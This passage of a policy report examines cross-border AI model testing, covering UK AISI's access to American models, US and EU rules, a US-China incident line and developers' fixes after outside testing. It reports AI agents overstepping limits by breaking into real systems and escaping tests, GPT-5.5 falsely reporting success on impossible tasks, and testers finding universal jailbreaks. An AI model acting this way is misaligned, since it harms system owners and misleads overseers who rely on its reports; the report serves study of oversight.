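Britain has no right to test American models. UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access before release, and until September 2026 the leading developers usually gave it. The first publicly known exception was Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's models for finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use it. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. He added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

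On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

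*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, cites a British official who confirmed the request, but describes it as a change of policy. Both accounts could be true, since American testers may also have gone first with earlier models and finished soon enough for the British to test them before release.

This time, the developers may not have given UK AISI their models before launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If that is right, customers could use the models before UK AISI had examined them. The institute could still test the public versions, but too late to get anything changed before the launch. The public versions also have their safeguards on, whereas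 UK AISI ran its July exercise with the developers' misuse filters off.

One argument for giving the home government access first is that a model that finds unknown flaws endangers anyone who has not fixed them, and each additional organisation that holds the model gives thieves another place to steal it from. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so the American policy gave the United States a head start on a danger that both countries face. The Espoo Convention also lets the state of origin look first, but it sets a deadline for telling neighbouring states, which the American policy did not.

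The British government responded mildly, saying that it was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Britain had no legal right to claim, so it appealed to a common interest. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had gone to the United Nations that week to offer Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and to promote UK AISI's work. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

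Access has since resumed, at least for Anthropic's models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so his statement did not settle whether access to their models had resumed. Better evidence came in November, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) listed UK AISI among the outside organisations that tested Anthropic's next model before its release.

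Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain got its access back by asking a close ally, and it had the world's best-funded government testing body to offer in return. Kenya would have had less to bargain with, so a treaty right to receive the assessment would be worth more to a country in its position than to Britain.

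### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American government's own access also began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums that gave US AISI access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memorandums were not legally binding and that US AISI planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. That plan led to the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By May 2026, US AISI's successor, CAISI, had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

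In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

In the same month, the government showed that it could also take a model off the market. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. It released Mythos 5, a more restricted counterpart, at the same time. Researchers then found a way around the safeguards, and the government responded with export controls on both models, according to News.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. The controls, which took effect on 12 June, barred Anthropic from providing the models to any foreign national, but the company suspended access for everyone, presumably because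 an online service cannot easily check its users' nationality. In a notice on the launch page, Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Fable 5 could then be released more widely, while Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

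Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the US government now licenses AI models in practice. It cites the export controls and GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI initially limited at the government's request.

The government's denial is accurate about the order. No rule requires a developer to get permission before a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without being stopped, and the controls came three days later.

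But a developer planning its next release has to consider those three days. Suppose the delay from giving the government early access costs a company $10 million, and a forced withdrawal would cost it $100 million. Early access is then worth the delay if it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by more than ten percentage points. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best models for over two weeks could easily believe that it does. That company would hand over the model, and it would have the same reason to agree if officials then asked for a narrower release. The developer therefore no longer fully controls the final decision, even though the procedure is formally voluntary.

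In August the US government introduced a framework for testing models' hacking ability, but The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not release details. Under an ordinary licensing system, a company would at least know what it had to show. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a model was withheld because it failed a test, because the test was unfinished, or because officials wanted an American head start. UK AISI faced this uncertainty in September.

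Supporters of a purely procedural duty have reason to take the American case seriously. A government that learns from an assessment that a model is dangerous will want to act, and most governments already have powers to do so, such as export controls or public contracts. A promise that the developer stays free to decide therefore depends on the government's willingness not to use those powers. Critics who think a procedural duty is too weak may find this reassuring, since the state of origin can stop a release without a new law.

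The reassurance for other countries is limited because export controls protect the country that imposes them. The June controls prohibited access only for foreign nationals. If American organisations use Mythos 5 to find a flaw in widely used software, the repair helps hospitals everywhere. But a flaw in how one Australian hospital has set up its network will remain until someone tests that network, and a hospital outside the approved group could not use Mythos 5 to do so.

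### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China share far less than the United States and Britain do, and they began with warnings. Their leaders discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in New York. The United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent called it an "incident line" and said the next step was to agree on protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

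Trump and Xi Jinping approved the plan at the White House a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical statements, though the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term "AI". Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The passages on the channel do not define an incident.

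In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

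The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. UK AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in a few days, so a low threshold could produce so many notices that officials might stop reading them. A high threshold would produce few notices, but some would arrive after the hospital had shut down.

The choice of reporting threshold depends partly on the channel's purpose. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same Straits Times article, worries that an agent from one country could accidentally get into the other's sensitive infrastructure, and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If the channel is meant to provide that assurance, even a harmless intrusion is worth reporting, because the other side could mistake it for an attack. A low threshold limited to government networks and critical infrastructure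 might work best.

Such a channel will do little about deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, treats separately from accidents. A government that has ordered an attack is unlikely to announce it. Reporting even an accident reveals sensitive information. An American official who reports that an agent got into a Chinese server also discloses what the model can do and that the server has a weakness. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

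He also points out that neither government can warn the other until its own companies tell it what happened, so both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the American official on the line would have had nothing to pass on until OpenAI reported the breach.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

An incident channel covers only the last part of what a full procedural duty would require. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the first sign that their talks might deal with assessment before deployment. But an exchange of best practices concerns methods. American officials could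 explain how they test models for hacking ability without telling China what they found in a particular model, or even that a release was coming.

The meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

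The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a reversal, since he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the narrower version, an army could let a machine choose thousands of individual targets once a general had started the operation. No written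 statement after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so neither government is committed to specific wording.

The reported results include neither a definition of an incident nor an agreement on testing before release. Two months is a short time for such negotiations, and several of the experts VOA interviewed beforehand had expected little more than a discussion of risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought the talks could help each side understand the dangers and build some confidence.

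### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

Two other initiatives in November addressed the same questions with more participants. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) names France and Canada among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

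Some of the companies that would discover an incident have signed the Paris Call, which gives it one advantage over the American-Chinese channel in sending alerts. OpenAI could warn Canada directly, without waiting for the US government. But the Call sets no deadline for alerts, so the month OpenAI took to email Australia would not clearly have broken the promise to send them.

The promise on testing is weaker still. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If the White House again asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold a model from a foreign government's testers, the companies could agree and say that testing by that government was not "appropriate" at the time. A developer's promise to another country is unreliable if its own government can ask the developer to break it. This is one reason the International Law Commission's articles place the duty to notify on the state of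 origin.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would go further than the Paris Call's testing clause, which allows case-by-case decisions on whether to involve an outsider at all. It could also give a country such as Kenya a source of test results that does not depend on its relations with Washington. However, the framework does not exist yet, and Guterres's call does not oblige anyone to test a model or send a warning.

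Such a body's access to the leading models would depend largely on the two countries that were not part of the Paris Call. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his government has so far preferred arrangements it can change by itself, as it did twice with Britain within a few weeks. Britain plans to make common principles for frontier AI the main subject of its presidency of the G20 group of leading economies, which includes both the United States and China.

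## What developers changed after outside tests found faults

UK AISI can report what it finds but has no power to make an American developer fix anything. An affected state would be in the same position under a procedural duty. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what they did after outside testers found faults in their models. These case reports can show that a finding reached people who acted on it, but not how often that happens, because the companies chose which cases to describe.

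### Six hours with GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. In six hours of expert work, the testers developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for many requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the method worked on every malicious request the company supplied for the test.

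OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model without that confirmation, and the card mentions no delay.

OpenAI had also run separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards, and it says the final version blocked every serious jailbreak those campaigns confirmed. It does not say whether that version also blocked UK AISI's method. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

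Rechecking the repair would probably not have taken long. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, completed its whole assessment of two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April. A rule that the tester must recheck a repair before release would only ensure that the developer had a result. The developer could still release the model if that result was bad.

### ChatGPT Agent and Claude in 2025

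CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its user, but attacked it only after its release in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI does not say how long CAISI's testing took or whether CAISI checked the fix.

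In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that screen requests and answers for harmful content.

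This is the best record of outside testers checking a developer's fixes. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks near the end of testing, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

OpenAI also had 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety make 110 attempts to get past ChatGPT Agent's defences. Sixteen attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and VentureBeat reports that engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch.

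Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Both institutes tested several versions, some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards, the largest repair in any of these accounts. Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak from the testers to improve its defences. It does not say how long each test lasted or mention any delay to a release.

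### Many repairs, few restrictions and no recorded delays

Nearly all the recorded changes are repairs to safeguards. Narrower releases are rarer and harder to connect to an outside test. OpenAI let only approved users use GPT-5.5 to search for software flaws on a large scale or combine them into attacks. OpenAI says tests of the model's abilities informed its safeguards. UK AISI, CAISI and the security company Irregular had run such tests, but OpenAI does not attribute the restriction to any of their tests in the system card.

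OpenAI planned to do the same with its next model, GPT-5.6, reserving the most sensitive abilities in cybersecurity and biology for trusted users after the general release. It said that during the limited preview before that release, it would reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix it and test again. A limited preview gives outsiders time to find faults while few people can exploit them.

None of these accounts records a delay or a cancellation. The nearest case is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

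The lack of reported delays and cancellations is weak evidence that they never happen. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so a cancelled model would normally have no card. If a developer has not announced a release date, outsiders cannot see a delay. Still, the pattern resembles environmental assessment, where developers often made small design changes and seldom dropped a project. Fixing a classifier costs an AI developer far less than losing a month of sales.

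The repairs also concern the kind of fault that is easiest to fix. Engineers can change a classifier without retraining the model it protects, but fixing a fault in the model's own behaviour may require new training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The system card reports this result but describes no change in response.

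On 28 September 2026, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks put malicious code into software that other people rely on. OpenAI had added computing-intensive monitoring for misaligned behaviour to Astra's public service, but it is unclear whether an outside finding prompted this.

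### Whether the developer would have made the fix anyway

The cause of a software repair is easier to trace than the cause of a change in a dam's design. CAISI reported two specific flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. The report almost certainly led to an earlier repair, but nobody can say how much earlier, because OpenAI's own staff, another tester or a criminal might have found the same flaws a week or a year later.

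The developer may already have had enough reason to make larger changes. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later announced changes it had made over the previous month, while it was still planning an independent review by METR, so those changes cannot have been a response to the review.

There is some evidence that safeguards have improved more generally. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The comparison does not show that outside testing caused the improvement, and UK AISI notes that safeguards vary between models. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. A foreign government that hears of a repair should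 therefore assume that an attack has become harder but is still possible, and keep preparing its hospitals.

Everyone involved had reason to present the 2025 work as a success. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, and UK AISI welcomed both in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A developer that ignored a finding would have little reason to publicise it, and a tester who depends on voluntary access would have reason to hesitate before complaining in public.

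### Access and time

UK AISI said its tests had benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. OpenAI gave it versions of models with some protections removed and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic let testers see its classifiers' scores, so they could tell which attempts were closer to getting past them. Real attackers don't have this access, so some of the faults would be much harder for them to find, but testers with only a few weeks need it to find what an attacker might discover over a year.

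Both companies concluded that they learn more by continuing to work with the same testers than from a single evaluation. This fits poorly with a duty modelled on the Espoo Convention, which provides for one assessment before one decision. A duty for AI might work better if testers began with early versions of the safeguards and returned after each major change.

Investigations after an incident also need time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face break-in for METR over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The investigators still established far more about the agents' behaviour than the public had known, but they could not follow the evidence outside those dates.

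Developers have fair reasons for limiting access. In July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI that it had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and OpenAI's models broke into the real one.

Secrecy can also limit what testers publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and see non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of the non-public evidence METR published, but none had editorial control, according to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also stated that, apart from removals noted in its report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A similar statement would help a foreign government reading a censored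 assessment, because the government would know whether an independent evaluator thought the missing material mattered.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Documents and model access are of limited use unless employees can explain them. In October 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni says he also worked on the case.

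KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. In a fuller version of his statement, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets, which he denies. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had been unable to get its IT staff to remove that access.

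OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a company statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

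The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak about Astra's design, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said the investigators suspected the information had reached the press through Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had examined the break-in for METR. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. OpenAI's security staff looked at the researchers' phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni said the company had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed its secrets first.

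The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and it may have a legitimate reason not to. The dispute may affect other employees whoever is right. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but if he is right about this, evaluators will learn less from the same formal access.

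Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic adopted such a rule that October, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Under the rule, Anthropic employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. OpenAI has since reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. A law on impact assessment could include a rule like Anthropic's and forbid developers from firing anyone for answering an evaluator's questions as the rule allows.

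## Whether developers follow rules to assess and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which repairs to describe, so their accounts cannot show what developers do when they have nothing good to report. Compliance audits and scorecards include every company that a rule or promise covers, even those that did nothing. They are good evidence of whether a company published a document, but weaker evidence of the quality of the assessment behind it, since scorers usually see only the public version. They also seldom show whether anyone changed a decision because of the assessment.

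### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is the nearest working example of a cross-border assessment duty, although it works differently from the Espoo Convention. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so an American developer must send its assessment directly to the EU, and the American government is not involved. In effect, the EU acts as an affected state that requires an assessment as a condition of access to its market.

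The strictest duties cover the most capable models, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply with them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer first writes a framework, a general policy for judging and reducing risks. Before releasing a model, it must then assess four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. It must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but it may use a word such as "moderate" instead of a figure.

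Under the code, independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or an early search found no qualified evaluators. The code suggests most tests need at least 20 business days.

The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the developer ran each test and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, though the AI Office can ask for more. This is better than reporting only a score, but five samples can easily miss a fault. Singapore's marking error in the joint pilot affected about 6 per cent of the answers, so five random samples would have had only a 27 per cent chance of including an affected answer.

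The code imposes one duty that is substantive rather than procedural. A developer may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and otherwise must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until they are. But the developer sets the standard for acceptable risk. It must define measurable levels of danger and justify them, and a developer with a high tolerance for risk could set them leniently.

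The timing also favours the developer, which need not send the AI Office its Model Report until the day of release. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later and provide a shorter one in the meantime. An official who finds a flaw in the reasoning will therefore be asking for changes to a model that customers already use or, if the weights are open, have already downloaded. The International Law Commission's articles would have given a neighbouring state up to six months to reply before the decision on whether to authorise the activity.

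The chapter requires even less consultation. Developers must state in their framework whether governments and other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed, but could comply by writing that they have none. They must publish a summary if one is necessary to deal with the risks, leaving out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards. The chapter doesn't require anyone to send the full report to a government outside the EU. The experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions because the office would hold information that nobody else has.

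The code sets firmer rules for reporting incidents. A developer must report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death. If the Medicare portal had been European and the breach serious enough to count, OpenAI would have had to submit a first report by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Australia.

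### Who signed

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Elon Musk's xAI agreed only to the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

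The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the code, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The list includes Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers. The code therefore covers most frontier developers in the United States but few in China, which matters because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

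### The first months of enforcement

The duties for the most advanced models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order measures to reduce a risk, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office turns first to talks with developers and may use its other powers where talks are not enough.

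The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish a summary is about the easiest in the Act to check, and these companies had not met it a year after it began. Some may not have been late, since the Act gives companies until August 2027 for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

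The Commission also wanted to know about the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports as the Act requires. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission could not tell from the reports how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, so it asked both companies.

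A legal dispute may decide how much the Act can do about such cases. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. An unnamed Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that some lawyers dispute that the Act reaches so far.

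The code gives the Commission some support, because signatories accept that they should assess risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act. The official's reading also fits poorly with a duty to assess risks beforehand, because a developer would learn that the Act covered its test only after the test had gone wrong.

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson quoted on 6 December said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

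The AI Office's ability to judge the quality of the reports it receives depends partly on the size of its staff. The lead drafters of the code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A small team with hundreds of reports could check that each one had arrived, but would struggle to examine the tests behind them.

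The Commission's account of this first period mentions talks, requests and replies, but no release that a developer changed or delayed because of the Act. The one cancelled release came at the end of September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the launch of its latest model over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Developers can therefore withhold a model, although their published accounts of outside tests record no such case. But Fladgate does not connect the decision with any legal duty. OpenAI's decision came at the end of a month in which several developers admitted that agents had escaped their tests, and the heads of four leading companies had endorsed a slowdown. Public alarm, the company's own tests and the new European powers could all have contributed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

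### California's SB 53

California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, regulates frontier AI at its origin through a law usually called SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk and then follow it. By the day it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessment and explains the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition has no territorial limit, so a developer should count deaths in Australia, but the law does not require it to notify the Australian government.

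SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public cannot see these filings, and other governments can see them only if California shares them, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But under the law, an agent escaping control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A breach like the one at Medicare could therefore fall outside the law, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project complained.

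The early public filings are poor evidence that the law changed much, because many developers had written similar documents before it existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The important change is that a large developer can now face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual sales would be $600 million.

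The Midas Project tried to use this part of the law almost immediately, alleging in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for hacking ability, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protection against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protection was necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public finding that OpenAI broke the law.

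Whoever was right, the case shows a weakness in making developers follow their own policies. Breaking a precise promise is easier to detect than breaking a vague one, so companies have a reason to make their promises vaguer when they revise their frameworks. The law would work better if someone other than the developer set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows much of the Californian model but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its duties are scheduled to begin on 1 January 2027, so it has no compliance record yet. Australia's planned law, unlike California's, would require companies to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not said when the rules would begin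 or which models they would cover.

### How companies kept voluntary promises

Before these laws, governments relied mainly on promises. In 2023, companies made eight commitments to the White House on issues such as outside testing and security. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, and METR reports that four more joined later. METR found only 12 published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one at the time of its count.

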